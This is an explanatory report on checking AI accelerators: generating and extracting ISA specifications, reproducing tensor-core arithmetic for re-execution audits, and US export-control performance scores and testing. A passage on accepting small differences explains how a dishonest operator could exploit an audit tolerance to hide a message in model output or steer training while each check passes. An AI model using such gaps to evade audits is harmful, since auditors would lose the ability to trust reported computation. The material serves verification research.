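Jain and colleagues then compared the oracles with other evidence. For Gemmini, they used RTL simulation, or Spike where RTL simulation would have taken more than an hour. For Intel, they wrote the definitions from Intel's manual and ran five instruction patterns from Intel's deep-learning library on a real Xeon processor, three of which used AMX. The outputs matched bit for bit. They did this to check their definitions, but the same comparison could be used to check the chip. The match is good evidence that a public document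 can be exact enough to predict what a commercial matrix unit outputs, although five patterns are a small sample.

### A compiler as a stress test

Generating a compiler is a demanding use of a specification because the specification must define what every instruction does. *Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions* (Jain, Pardeshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACT, which takes a TAIDL definition and produces the chip-specific part of a compiler. The generated compiler first rewrites the requested computation into many equivalent forms, stored in one graph, and looks for forms that consist only of the chip's instructions. It then treats the placement of data in the scratchpads as a constraint problem and searches for addresses at which nothing overwrites data the program still needs.

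Jain and colleagues used ACT to generate compilers for six platforms: Trainium, AMX, the first TPU, Gemmini and two other academic designs. These compilers matched or outperformed existing compilers and expert-written libraries, by up to 6.88 times. For Trainium, ACT's code-generation coverage was 2.3 times that of Amazon's own compiler. However, the Trainium definition describes NKI, so the experiment supports the accuracy of that published language but provides no evidence about the proprietary instructions beneath it. ACT also needed separate cost models to choose fast code, because a TAIDL definition contains no information about speed.

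### Extracting a specification from the circuit

An expert still had to write each TAIDL definition by hand, which takes weeks according to Gao and colleagues. Their tool, TensorLift, generates the definition from the RTL.

It starts with an existing program, autoGenILA, which derives a formula for how each instruction changes each piece of visible state. To do this, autoGenILA follows the circuit through the necessary cycles with symbols in place of numbers. The formulas match the RTL bit for bit by construction, but people can hardly read them. For example, Gemmini has a 16 × 16 grid of identical processing elements, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. For one of these elements, this stage produces 686 lines of code, most of which shuffle individual bits.

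TensorLift then runs eight passes over the code:

1. Collapse long chains that copy a number's sign bit into one "widen this number" operation.
2. Remove pairs of operations that shorten a number and widen it again for no purpose.
3. Trace additions back to multipliers, and label each pair as a multiply-and-add.
4. Fill in the control inputs that an instruction fixes, so that hardware modes it never uses disappear.
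5. Look for patterns that suggest clamping, where a value too large for its format becomes the largest allowed one.
6. Join chains of multiply-and-adds into loops.
7. Label a loop as a dot product if it has the right shape.
8. Sort the inputs into memories and control settings, and record this for the final step.

The 686 lines become 49, and 17 of those contain the calculation, `clamp(dot(A,B)+C)`. A last stage turns the labelled code into a TAIDL definition. Most passes only attach labels, so an instruction that fits no pattern should become an opaque block rather than get a wrong meaning.

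A reduction of 93% is unusual. Across all 156 files from Gemmini and VTA, the code shrank by 26%, from about 1.21 million lines to 895,000. Most of what remains is control logic, such as address calculations and instruction decoding, which doesn't correspond to a simple matrix formula. The largest Gemmini module took almost an hour and a half to process.

Gao and colleagues used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to show that parts of the simplified code are equivalent to the extracted formulas. For Gemmini, the proofs cover the multiply-and-add for all 2<sup>60</sup> input combinations, the selection logic for one of its dataflow modes, and the copying of data between memories. The multiply-and-add proof took about 25 milliseconds because Z3 analyzes the formula instead of trying inputs one at a time. This proof applies to all 256 processing elements because they are identical. For VTA, the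 proofs cover 13 parts of the data path in four modules.

They tested the rest without proving it, comparing outputs with data from Spike for pooling (which shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each patch), convolution, and the complete `mvin` and `mvout` sequences. They did not prove the final assembly into TAIDL either, but argue that its rules are few, fixed and the same for every chip.

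Even the proof for the processing element seems to cover less than the full formula. Z3 checked the expression `sext(a*b + trunc(c))`, which shortens a number by dropping its upper bits, so a number that doesn't fit wraps round. In an 8-bit format, 130 would become −126, whereas a clamp would give 127. The clamp in the formula is a label that pass 5 attaches without changing the operation, so a proof about the operation doesn't show that the label is right. A tester would want to try inputs that overflow.

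To test the extracted Gemmini definition, Gao and colleagues gave it to ACT, which they had extended to handle convolutions and programs with many layers. On seven benchmarks, including two complete image-recognition networks, the generated code came within about 5% of handwritten code in cycle counts and was 1.4% better on average. Those counts came from Spike, which Jain and colleagues classify as a functional simulator, so the test is stronger evidence that the definition is usable than that the code is fast.

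### Features missing from the handwritten reference

A specification extracted from a design inherits the design's bugs, so it can reveal them only when compared with an independently written document. For VTA, the extracted behaviour agreed with the published specification, which TensorLift does not take as input.

For Gemmini it did not agree. Gao and colleagues compared their result with the handwritten TAIDL definition that Jain and colleagues had released, and found three features of the hardware that it omitted or oversimplified:

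- Gemmini has three sets of load settings, each with its own stride (the spacing between rows in main memory) and four other values. The handwritten definition has a single stride.
- It has a pooling engine with 12 configuration registers, which the handwritten definition leaves out entirely.
- It has circuits that rearrange image data for convolution as the data arrives. The handwritten definition lacks these as well.

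The definition also contained four operations that no Gemmini circuit performs, including softmax, a standard step in language models. Software on the host processor does that work.

Each kind of error would mislead an inspector differently. A program that loads two matrices with different strides, as tiled multiplication often does, would produce correct results on the chip and different ones in the handwritten model, so a chip that works as designed would fail. The missing pooling engine would go unnoticed, because tests derived from the model would never use it and the chip would pass them all. Gemmini's source code is public, and Jain and colleagues wrote their definition for a simulator that replays individual instructions, not to hide anything. If experts working in good faith can overlook a whole unit of an open design, passing such tests is weak evidence that a closed design has no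 hidden instructions.

TensorLift found these omissions because it had the RTL. Gao and colleagues list Google's TPU and Intel's AMX as having no open RTL, and NVIDIA doesn't release the RTL of its GPUs either. Gao and colleagues also don't claim that TensorLift works on RTL that optimisation tools have already rearranged, and they expect the index-handling parts of chips for sparse matrices to stay at the level of individual bits. A commercial maker could run the tool on its own design and publish the resulting definition without releasing the RTL, but outsiders would then have to trust that the company had used the RTL of the chip it sells.

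## Can an auditor reproduce a chip's results from its specification?

An auditor can check what a chip computed by re-execution, which means running part of the reported computation again and comparing the results. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that sells access to a language model but secretly serves a smaller one to cut costs. An auditor with a copy of the declared model could give it the same prompt and random seed and check whether it produces the same next word. A company could also train a customer's model for fewer steps than it promised. To catch this, an auditor could start from a saved copy of the partly trained model, repeat the next few hundred steps, and compare the result with the company's next saved copy.

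PTX permits many results for matrix instructions given the same inputs, so an auditor must either find out exactly how the chip calculates or accept small differences that a dishonest operator might exploit. If the specification permitted only one result, a one-bit difference would reveal a false declaration or a faulty chip.

### Why the order of additions matters

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant bits. FP16, a 16-bit format common in AI, has 11 significant bits, and the 32-bit format FP32 has 24. The hardware has to round any result that needs more significant bits than the format has.

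Badash and colleagues show that the result of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in FP16 depends on the order of addition. Adding the two large numbers first gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. If −65,504 and 1 are added first, the exact answer is −65,503, but this rounds to −65,504 because FP16 numbers are 32 apart near 65,504, the largest number in the format. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, specifies the result of each addition. A matrix multiplication consists mostly of long sums, so its result also depends on the order of the additions and on how many bits the hardware keeps between them.

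The PTX manual does not specify these choices. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* quotes the 2020 edition, which guarantees that a tensor core multiplies with "at least single precision" (FP32), and that it adds with at least that precision if the inputs to the sum or its output are in FP32. The manual continues: "The accumulation order, rounding and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified." Accumulation means adding up the products, and subnormal numbers are the ones closest to zero, which have fewer significant bits than the rest. Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025) quote the same sentence in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* and call the documentation unhelpful. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) report the same gap for AMD's GPUs in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*.

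An auditor therefore can't predict a tensor core's exact output from the manual, except for 64-bit arithmetic. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) found in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* that the 64-bit tensor cores of the A100 and H100 follow IEEE 754 and add one product at a time. This helps scientific computing more than AI, which mostly uses numbers with fewer bits.

### Three chips, three answers

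With 16-bit inputs and FP32 output, an NVIDIA tensor core adds several products and the running total in one block:

1. It multiplies each pair of inputs exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total.
3. It shifts the other numbers to the right until they all share that exponent, and drops any bits that fall off the end of the accumulator, the part of the circuit that adds them.
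4. It adds the shifted numbers.
5. It rescales the sum and drops the bits that do not fit into FP32.

The V100, released in 2017, adds four products per block, the A100 eight and the H100 sixteen. Khattak and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found 24-bit accumulators on the V100, 25-bit on the A100 and 26-bit on the H100. These counts include one bit before the binary point, so when the largest number in a block is 1, the last place kept is 2<sup>−23</sup> on the V100, 2<sup>−24</sup> on the A100 and 2<sup>−25</sup> on the H100.

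Suppose a program adds 1, a very small number and −1 in one block:

| Accumulator | Last place kept | 1 + 2<sup>−24</sup> − 1 | 1 + 2<sup>−25</sup> − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bits (V100) | 2<sup>−23</sup> | 0 | 0 |
| 25 bits (A100) | 2<sup>−24</sup> | 2<sup>−24</sup> | 0 |
| 26 bits (H100) | 2<sup>−25</sup> | 2<sup>−24</sup> | 2<sup>−25</sup> |

Only the H100 gets both sums right, but the PTX manual permits all of these answers. An auditor who redid the sums in FP32 on an ordinary processor would get 0 both times by adding from left to right, or the exact answer both times by cancelling the two large numbers first.

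Even an error of 2<sup>−24</sup>, about 0.00000006, can matter, because a large model computes a huge number of such sums and each layer's output is the next layer's input. According to Badash and colleagues, small discrepancies can accumulate during training until the finished models have different weights and make different predictions.

The studies do not all count bits the same way. Khattak and Mikaitis include two bits before the binary point, which gives 25, 26 and 27 bits for the same three chips. Badash and colleagues report 24 bits for Ampere, the A100's generation, and 25 for Hopper, the H100's. They say they include the leading bit, but in their own Ampere test a product of 2<sup>−24</sup> was retained when added to 1, which takes 25 bits by that count. Their measurement agrees with the others, but a programmer who built a simulator from the reported width alone could make the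 accumulator one bit too short.

### Recovering the rules from outside

Researchers worked out these rules without NVIDIA's design files, by choosing inputs that would produce different outputs on different designs. PTX suits this work, and NVIDIA lists hand-coding "architecture tests" among PTX's purposes.

Valpey and colleagues wrote competing designs as formulas, used a theorem prover to find inputs for which the designs would give different results, and ran those inputs on a real GPU. This corrected an earlier finding by Fasi and colleagues, whose hand-made tests had suggested that tensor cores round towards zero. If a chip rounds 2 − 2<sup>−40</sup> towards zero, it should return the largest FP32 number below 2, which is 2 − 2<sup>−23</sup>. The Volta and Turing chips returned 2, because the smaller number was shifted out entirely before the subtraction. Most of the searches took less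 than a second with the faster prover. One search, meant to show that Ampere's adder needs four spare bits for carries, reached its six-hour limit without an answer.

Badash and colleagues tested the order in which chips add the 17 numbers in a sum (16 products and the running total). They made some of the numbers huge, chosen so that they cancelled out, and made the rest tiny. Then they repeated the sum with zeros in place of the huge numbers. If the two results agreed in every bit, the chip must have finished adding the huge numbers before it included any of the tiny ones. On Ampere, the results agreed only when the huge numbers were the running total and the first eight products, so the chip adds those nine numbers first and the other eight afterwards. Hopper adds all 17 at once.

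Targeted tests can detect only the behaviors that somebody thought to test for, so Khattak and Mikaitis used theirs to build a first model of each chip and then compared it with the chip on random inputs. In one set of 100,000 random FP16 inputs, the first model did not match the chip on 22.5% of inputs for the V100 and 13% for the H100. The models did not account for the chips adding products without rescaling them first. On a V100, adding two copies of 2<sup>−23</sup> to 1.5 × 1.5 gives 2.25 + 2<sup>−22</sup>, while adding them to 1 × 2.25 gives 2.25. The results differ because the chip leaves the product 1.5 × 1.5 in a form that keeps one more binary place, so the small numbers are not lost. No earlier study had reported this, including those that used theorem provers.

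The revised V100 model passed every test. The models of newer chips still failed for some extremely small numbers in two formats that the V100 lacks: BF16, which has a wider range than FP16, and TF32, which has 19 bits despite its name. Khattak and Mikaitis learned of this from a user who reported a mismatch on GitHub. The newer chips never align products to an exponent below a fixed minimum, which is −132 on Ampere and −133 on Hopper. Adding this rule made the models match the chips on all the tests.

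AMD's chips calculate quite differently, and they also differ from one another. Khattak and colleagues found that the MI100 adds each block of 16-bit products exactly and rounds once at the end. The later MI210 and MI250 add the products in pairs, round after each addition, and replace subnormal numbers with zero. The MI300 rounds some intermediate values downwards, so reversing the sign of every input can change the size of the answer. For example, adding 2<sup>−24</sup> + 2<sup>−25</sup> to a product of 1 gives 1, but the same sum with every sign reversed gives −(1 + 2<sup>−23</sup>).

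| Study | Chips | Input formats | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valpey and colleagues | Titan V, RTX 2080 Ti, RTX A6000 | FP16 | Inputs that a theorem prover chose for each question | A model for each generation; one query unanswered |
| Khattak and Mikaitis | 11 NVIDIA GPUs, from the V100 to the B200 | 8, 16 and 19 bits | 10 million random inputs in most settings, 100 million in one | No mismatches in the final models |
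| Badash and colleagues | NVIDIA's Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper generations | FP16, BF16, FP8 | 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices | No mismatches |
| Khattak and colleagues | AMD MI100, MI210, MI250, MI300A, MI300X | FP16 and BF16; on the MI300 also 8 and 19 bits | 1 million random inputs per setting; 10 to 20 million on the MI300 | No mismatches in the final models |

*MMA-Sim* (2025) models tensor cores and matrix cores using a similar mix of chosen and random inputs. The paper states that the MI300 keeps 31 binary places at one step, but Khattak and colleagues found 32 in their tests, and the code published with the paper also uses 32. An auditor should therefore rely on the code and its test results, and treat the written description as a guide.

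### A match on random inputs is good evidence, but not proof

The researchers tested these final models on only a tiny share of the possible inputs, which is not enough to verify them. Khattak and Mikaitis estimate that two rows of sixteen 8-bit numbers can take about 10<sup>77</sup> different values.

Khattak and colleagues calculated how much a clean test is worth. Let $p$ be the chance that the model and the chip disagree on one random input. If every value of $p$ seemed equally likely beforehand, and $N$ tests turn up no mismatch, then with probability $1-\epsilon$

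$$p < 1-\epsilon^{1/(N+1)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{N+1}.$$

For 10 million tests and $\epsilon$ = one in a million, $p$ is below about 1.4 in a million. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 4.3 billion sums of 16 products each, so this bound still allows nearly 6,000 mismatches, though the true number may well be zero. The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and the numbers in a real AI model are distributed differently.

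Incomplete models passed large tests. At one stage of the AMD study, the MI300 model matched the chip on at least a million random inputs in every format. The next run, with 1.25 million FP16 inputs, produced one mismatch, which led to another correction. In the NVIDIA study, an A100 model that omitted the minimum exponent matched the chip on all 100,000 inputs from one range of very small numbers but failed on 0.006% of the inputs from another.

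Khattak and Mikaitis reply that the recovered designs are simple. The chips discard the shifted-out bits entirely, so many complicated special cases can't arise, and a mix of random and targeted tests should cover the rest. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the recovered design is already roughly right.

Errors in the model are more likely to make an auditor accuse an honest operator than miss a cheating one. A cheating operator would benefit from an error only if its false output matched the model's wrong prediction in every bit. An honest operator could fail the check whenever the model was wrong, but the auditor could settle the dispute by running the same block on a real GPU of the same type.

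### From one instruction to a whole workload

An exact model of one instruction is not enough to reproduce a workload, because the result also depends on how software combines the instructions. On an H100, each entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 product needs 256 blocks of 16 products. A program can add the blocks one after another, or divide them among groups of threads and add the partial totals. NVIDIA's libraries select between such methods based on the matrices' shapes and formats, and the simulator that Khattak and Mikaitis released is not designed to reproduce this selection. An auditor needs the exact program that ran, or a record of the order in which it added.

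This is a practical problem for companies that serve many users, because they normally process several requests together as a batch, and the batch size affects the shapes of the matrices. The same question can therefore get a slightly different numerical result depending on how busy the service is. Badash and colleagues note that software can prevent this by enforcing a consistent order of operations. Without that, an auditor would need to know which requests ran together, including those from other customers.

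Training usually involves many chips, which must add up their partial results over a network. The total can depend on the number of chips, which chip held which part of the data, and the order in which the communication software combined their results. Badash and colleagues leave distributed training to future work. They also have not yet built their simulators into a complete model, and say that convolutions and attention, a central operation in language models, will need more reverse engineering.

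The auditor must also know which chip ran the program, and even that may not be enough to determine how the arithmetic was done. Khattak and Mikaitis found that an H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers in two ways. The PTX instruction `mma.sync` converts them to 16 bits and uses the 16-bit tensor core, which keeps 25 bits after the binary point, while `wgmma` uses a dedicated 8-bit unit that keeps only 13. The same PTX instruction can also run on different hardware in different chip generations. Valpey and colleagues report that `mma.m8n8k4` used the tensor cores on older chips but becomes a series of ordinary multiply-and-add instructions on Ampere. An auditor should therefore ask for the SASS as well as the PTX.

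A perfect match still does not identify the chip. For 16-bit inputs, the A2 behaves exactly like the A100, a much larger GPU, and the B200 behaves like the H100.

The simulation's speed limits how much an auditor can check. The simulator from Badash and colleagues took about 47 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro to reproduce one Hopper multiplication of 4,096 × 4,096 FP16 matrices. An H100 at its peak rate would need about 0.14 milliseconds. At that ratio, the Apple processor would take about four days to check one second of one H100's work. Badash and colleagues argue that slow software is tolerable because an auditor needs to reproduce a computation only once, and they expect a GPU version to be faster. Their argument is reasonable for a short sample, but nobody could recheck a whole training run this way.

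### Accepting small differences

Badash and colleagues explain that the alternatives to simulating the chip each have drawbacks. An operator can switch off the hardware features that make results vary, but this often slows the work considerably. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed in 2024 that the operator instead round intermediate results more coarsely so that small differences disappear. Two machines can still round differently if a value lies almost exactly halfway between two steps, so the operator records its rounding decisions for the auditor to copy, and storing these records is expensive. Srivastava and Boneh also co-wrote *Hawkeye*.

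An auditor can also allow a tolerance. TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues published in 2025, checks answers from language models with a locality-sensitive hash, a fingerprint that stays similar when the data change slightly. Badash and colleagues describe it as a heuristic that treats the differences between machines as small enough to ignore. They accept that it may work in many practical cases, but object that nobody has shown that it works against an operator who deliberately exploits the tolerance.

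A tolerance should catch crude cheating, such as serving a much smaller model, because the results would differ by far more than rounding errors. The auditor also doesn't have to reconstruct every batch and every order of addition. But the tolerance must be wide enough to accept honest operators' results, and that width depends partly on the hardware. The H100's 8-bit unit drops everything beyond 13 binary places, while the B200's keeps 25, so the last place kept on the H100 is 4,096 times as coarse. If the rules allow either chip for 8-bit work, an operator with B200s gets a tolerance meant for the H100's larger errors.

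If the auditor tolerates small numerical differences, an operator could use that tolerance to hide a message in a language model's output. When the model gives two candidate words almost the same score, a difference within the tolerance can determine which one it outputs. If this happens for one word in a hundred, the operator could choose between two words about 100 times in a 10,000-word answer. That is enough to hide a message of about 100 bits, and the auditor would accept every choice. With an exact comparison, the auditor would see a mismatch at the first altered word.

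Small changes can add up during training. If an honest operator's rounding errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, and after 10,000 steps their sum is typically about 100 times the size of one error. A dishonest operator could push every step in the same direction and move the model by up to 10,000 times the change allowed in one step. Real training is more complicated because each change affects later steps. But if the auditor restarts every check from the operator's own saved copy, as re-execution of samples requires, each stretch can pass while the model drifts steadily away from the one honest training would have produced.

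## Can a specification certify how fast a chip is?

Re-execution can show what a chip computed, but not how fast the chip could have computed it, and US export rules depend mostly on speed. Because an ISA doesn't specify speed, export officials start from the maker's advertised peak speed, which is usually well above the speed an owner gets. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, have developed a kind of specification that predicts the speed a chip reaches in practice, but they left GPUs for later work.

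### Calculating the peak speed of an H100

Peak speed is the rate a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit did useful work in every clock cycle. For the H100 SXM5, the version for large servers, the peak for 16-bit numbers is

$$132 \times 4 \times 512 \times 2 \times 1.83\ \text{GHz} \approx 989 \text{ trillion operations per second.}$$

The 132 is the number of streaming multiprocessors, the processor blocks among which the chip divides its threads. NVIDIA's slides for the 2022 Hot Chips conference confirm this. Each block has four tensor cores, which run at 1.83 GHz according to notes by Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. Each tensor core completes 512 multiply-and-adds per cycle, each of which counts by convention as two operations.

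Anyone can check the 512 against advertised figures. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, lists 1,979 trillion operations per second "with sparsity". This rate applies only to matrices in which at least two of every four numbers are zero, which lets the chip skip half the work. The rate for ordinary (dense) matrices is half that, about 989 trillion, and dividing it by the other four factors gives 512.

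The instruction set does not specify the number of blocks or the clock speed. NVIDIA sells three H100 products that accept the same machine instructions but differ in peak performance. The clock speeds below are calculated from Spheron's other figures, assuming that each tensor core does 512 multiply-and-adds per clock cycle in all three products. TPP is the score that US export rules use.

| | H100 SXM5 | H100 PCIe | H100 NVL |
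|---|---|---|---|
| Processor blocks | 132 | 114 | 132 |
| Dense 16-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | 989.5 | 756.5 | 835.5 |
| Clock speed that this implies | 1.83 GHz | 1.62 GHz | 1.55 GHz |
| TPP | 15,832 | 12,104 | 13,368 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 2,000 | 3,900 |

An inspector with a perfect description of every Hopper instruction could not tell from it which column a chip belongs in. According to Lockwood, the complete Hopper chip has 144 blocks, so even the SXM5 version uses only some of them.

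### The score in the export rules

The US Department of Commerce sets export limits through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full entry for AI chips, number 3A090 on the control list. It defines total processing performance (TPP) as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length},$$

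added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-adds (D = A × B + C) in trillions per second. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip supports several formats, the one with the highest TPP counts. Only the dense rate counts, so advertising a higher speed "with sparsity" doesn't raise the score.

The A100's advertised peak is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100 SXM5 scores 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half, so the score is the same. Multiplying by bit length therefore prevents a maker from changing the score by quoting a different format.

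The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only logic dies made with modern non-planar transistors count towards the area. In the February 2025 text, the thresholds are:

| Category | A chip belongs here if it has |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of at least 4,800; or TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

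Without the density test, a buyer could get around a limit on TPP by combining many small chips that each fall below it. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches a density of 5.92 if its area is 270 square millimetres or less. Spreading the same performance over 540 square millimetres would halve the density and take the chip out of both categories, but also make it more expensive to produce.

A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt from both categories if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Two chips with identical circuits could therefore have different legal status because their makers marketed them differently.

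TPP itself also comes from the maker's documents. The entry requires the theoretical maximum, which is assumed to be "the highest value the manufacturer claims" in its literature. Officials can therefore classify a chip without owning one, but the score is only as reliable as the maker's claim.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

When a rule depends on a published number, a chipmaker can design a chip to fall below it. The first AI chip controls, in October 2022, applied only to chips that reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800, which kept the A100's processing speed but cut the rate of its links to other GPUs from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It similarly modified the H100 to make the H800, cutting the link rate from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

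A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria with simpler ones, dropping the transfer rate and adding performance density. The A800 and H800 had kept almost all of their processing speed, so the new rule covered both. BIS disagreed with complaints that only a few specialists could understand the 2022 rule, but said the new text would make the calculations simpler.

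NVIDIA then introduced the H20. Its dense 16-bit peak of 148 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its memory bandwidth, which the thresholds did not cover, was 4,000 gigabytes per second, higher than the H100 SXM5's. The United States restricted the H20 anyway in 2025 and allowed some sales from that August, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026), which cites NVIDIA.

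Export officials had trouble with speed formulas long before AI chips. In 2006 the United States replaced a measure called composite theoretical performance. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the formula had not kept up with computer architecture and gave similar scores to computers built from cheap, widely available processors and to specialised vector machines of much greater military importance. TPP has a similar weakness because it measures one operation that currently dominates AI.

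### What a laboratory must confirm before an H200 goes to China

In December 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee (JD Supra, 2026). The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. The bureau previously reviewed applications for such exports with a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

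The exporter must also keep the combined TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau at or below 50% of the combined TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The exports may not delay US orders, and the buyer must screen its customers to keep out military users, including those who would connect remotely.

The most unusual condition is independent testing. A laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the United States, although it may test a representative sample instead of every chip. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there, and have no financial stake in the deal apart from its fee. It must confirm that four figures are at or below those in the application: TPP, memory bandwidth, the transfer rate to other devices, and the amount of memory in the package. The exporter must also declare the chip's peak power consumption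 at maximum TPP, but the rule doesn't list this among the figures the laboratory must confirm.

The press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) describes the tests as verifying "performance and security", but none of the four figures concerns security. The rule calls for the laboratory to confirm the chip's "technical capabilities and functions", which could cover more than those figures, but it doesn't define a security test.

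Sampling should work well against widespread cheating. If 1% of the chips in a large shipment were faster than declared, a random sample of 100 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance. The laboratory needs to choose the sample, because an exporter could hand over only chips that match the declaration.

Confirming TPP on a single chip is harder, because the rule requires an upper bound on speed and a speed test gives only a lower one. Suppose a laboratory's best program reaches 700 trillion operations per second on a chip with a declared peak of 989 trillion. A better program or a higher clock speed might still take the chip past 989 trillion. To rule that out, the laboratory would need to know how many units can be active, how much each can do per cycle and how fast the clock can go. These are details of the microarchitecture,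 and the maker is the main source for them. Memory capacity is easier to confirm, since a laboratory can identify the memory chips in the package and look up their capacity.

By December 2026 the January policy was still in place, but little trade was happening under it. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter mainland China, where the government also restricts imports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that the official in charge of BIS had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

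BIS issued another rule on 16 November, aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides such customers with more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s or H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for US-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. TPP was first used to classify single chips, but it now also measures access to whole data centres, so any error in a chip's TPP carries over to the total.

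### Why the chip with the higher peak can be slower

A chip reaches its peak only if data arrive fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. When a language model answers one user, the chip reads almost every weight in the model for each new word, multiplies it by another number and adds the result to a total. A 16-bit weight is two bytes and needs two operations, so the chip does one operation per byte it reads. The H100 SXM5 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, which limits it to 3.35 trillion operations per second, about a third of 1% of its peak. Its 50-megabyte cache is far too small to hold a large model, so it has to read the weights from memory again for every word.

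Serving several users at once raises the limit, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. With 64 users, the limit is about 214 trillion operations per second. Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only at about 295 users, and this calculation ignores the other data the chip has to move.

When serving a single user, a chip with lower TPP can be faster if it has more memory bandwidth. The H100 NVL's TPP is 16% lower than the SXM5's, but it reads memory 16% faster, so it should produce words about 16% faster. The H20 has only 15% of the SXM5's TPP but would produce words about 19% faster. In training, which processes many words together, the H20 would be much slower. A limit on TPP alone therefore restricts training more than answering questions, and the bandwidth limit in the January 2026 rule reduces that difference.

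The speed of the links between chips matters when a job is too large for one chip. Suppose each training step takes 30 milliseconds of arithmetic, followed by 10 milliseconds of exchanging results over links that carry 900 gigabytes per second. Over the H800's links, which carry 400 gigabytes per second, the exchange would take 22.5 milliseconds, lengthening the whole step from 40 milliseconds to 52.5. The H800 would complete about 24% fewer steps per second, even though both chips have the same TPP. Software can avoid some of this delay by calculating and communicating at the same time.

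Utilisation is the share of the hardware's peak speed that a job achieves. Meta reported 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model, trained on up to 16,000 H100s in 2024. Utilisation depends on the software as well as the chip, so a buyer with better programmers gets more speed from the same hardware.

The clock speed adds further uncertainty. A chip lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot or reaches its power limit, which is 700 watts for the SXM5. At 1.4 GHz the peak would be 757 trillion operations per second, close to that of the PCIe version. Lockwood also lists a 1.98 GHz clock for the SXM5's higher-precision arithmetic. If an owner could run the tensor cores at that speed, the TPP would rise to about 17,130.

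A maker can limit a chip's speed in the silicon, for example by permanently disconnecting some processor blocks, or in firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. Both kinds of limit give the same result in a speed test, but new firmware may remove a firmware limit. In 2021 NVIDIA sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limiter to deter cryptocurrency miners, then accidentally released a test driver that switched the limiter off. A laboratory that tested an export chip with a firmware limit could honestly certify a speed that the owner later exceeded. The export rules don't settle which speed counts, because they call for the theoretical maximum but allow the maker's claimed figure.

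### A specification for delivered speed

A more informative document would predict how long a chip takes on a particular job. *Performance Interfaces for Hardware Accelerators* (Ma, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that makers supply a "performance interface" with each accelerator for this purpose. It is a short program that takes a description of the input and returns the time the accelerator will need, without calculating the job's output.

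To produce one, an engineer first describes the accelerator as a Latency Petri Net (LPN), a network of queues called places. The items in the queues are called tokens, and a token might stand for an instruction or a block of an image. Each token carries a time stamp and only those properties that affect timing, such as the type of an instruction.

Transitions move tokens from place to place and represent the units that do the work. Each has three parts:

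- The guard decides whether the transition can start. It checks that enough tokens are waiting and, if necessary, what kind they are.
- The delay is the number of clock cycles the transition takes. It can depend on the tokens' properties. The transition locks its input tokens during this time so that no other transition can take them.
- The producer function creates the output tokens when the delay is over.

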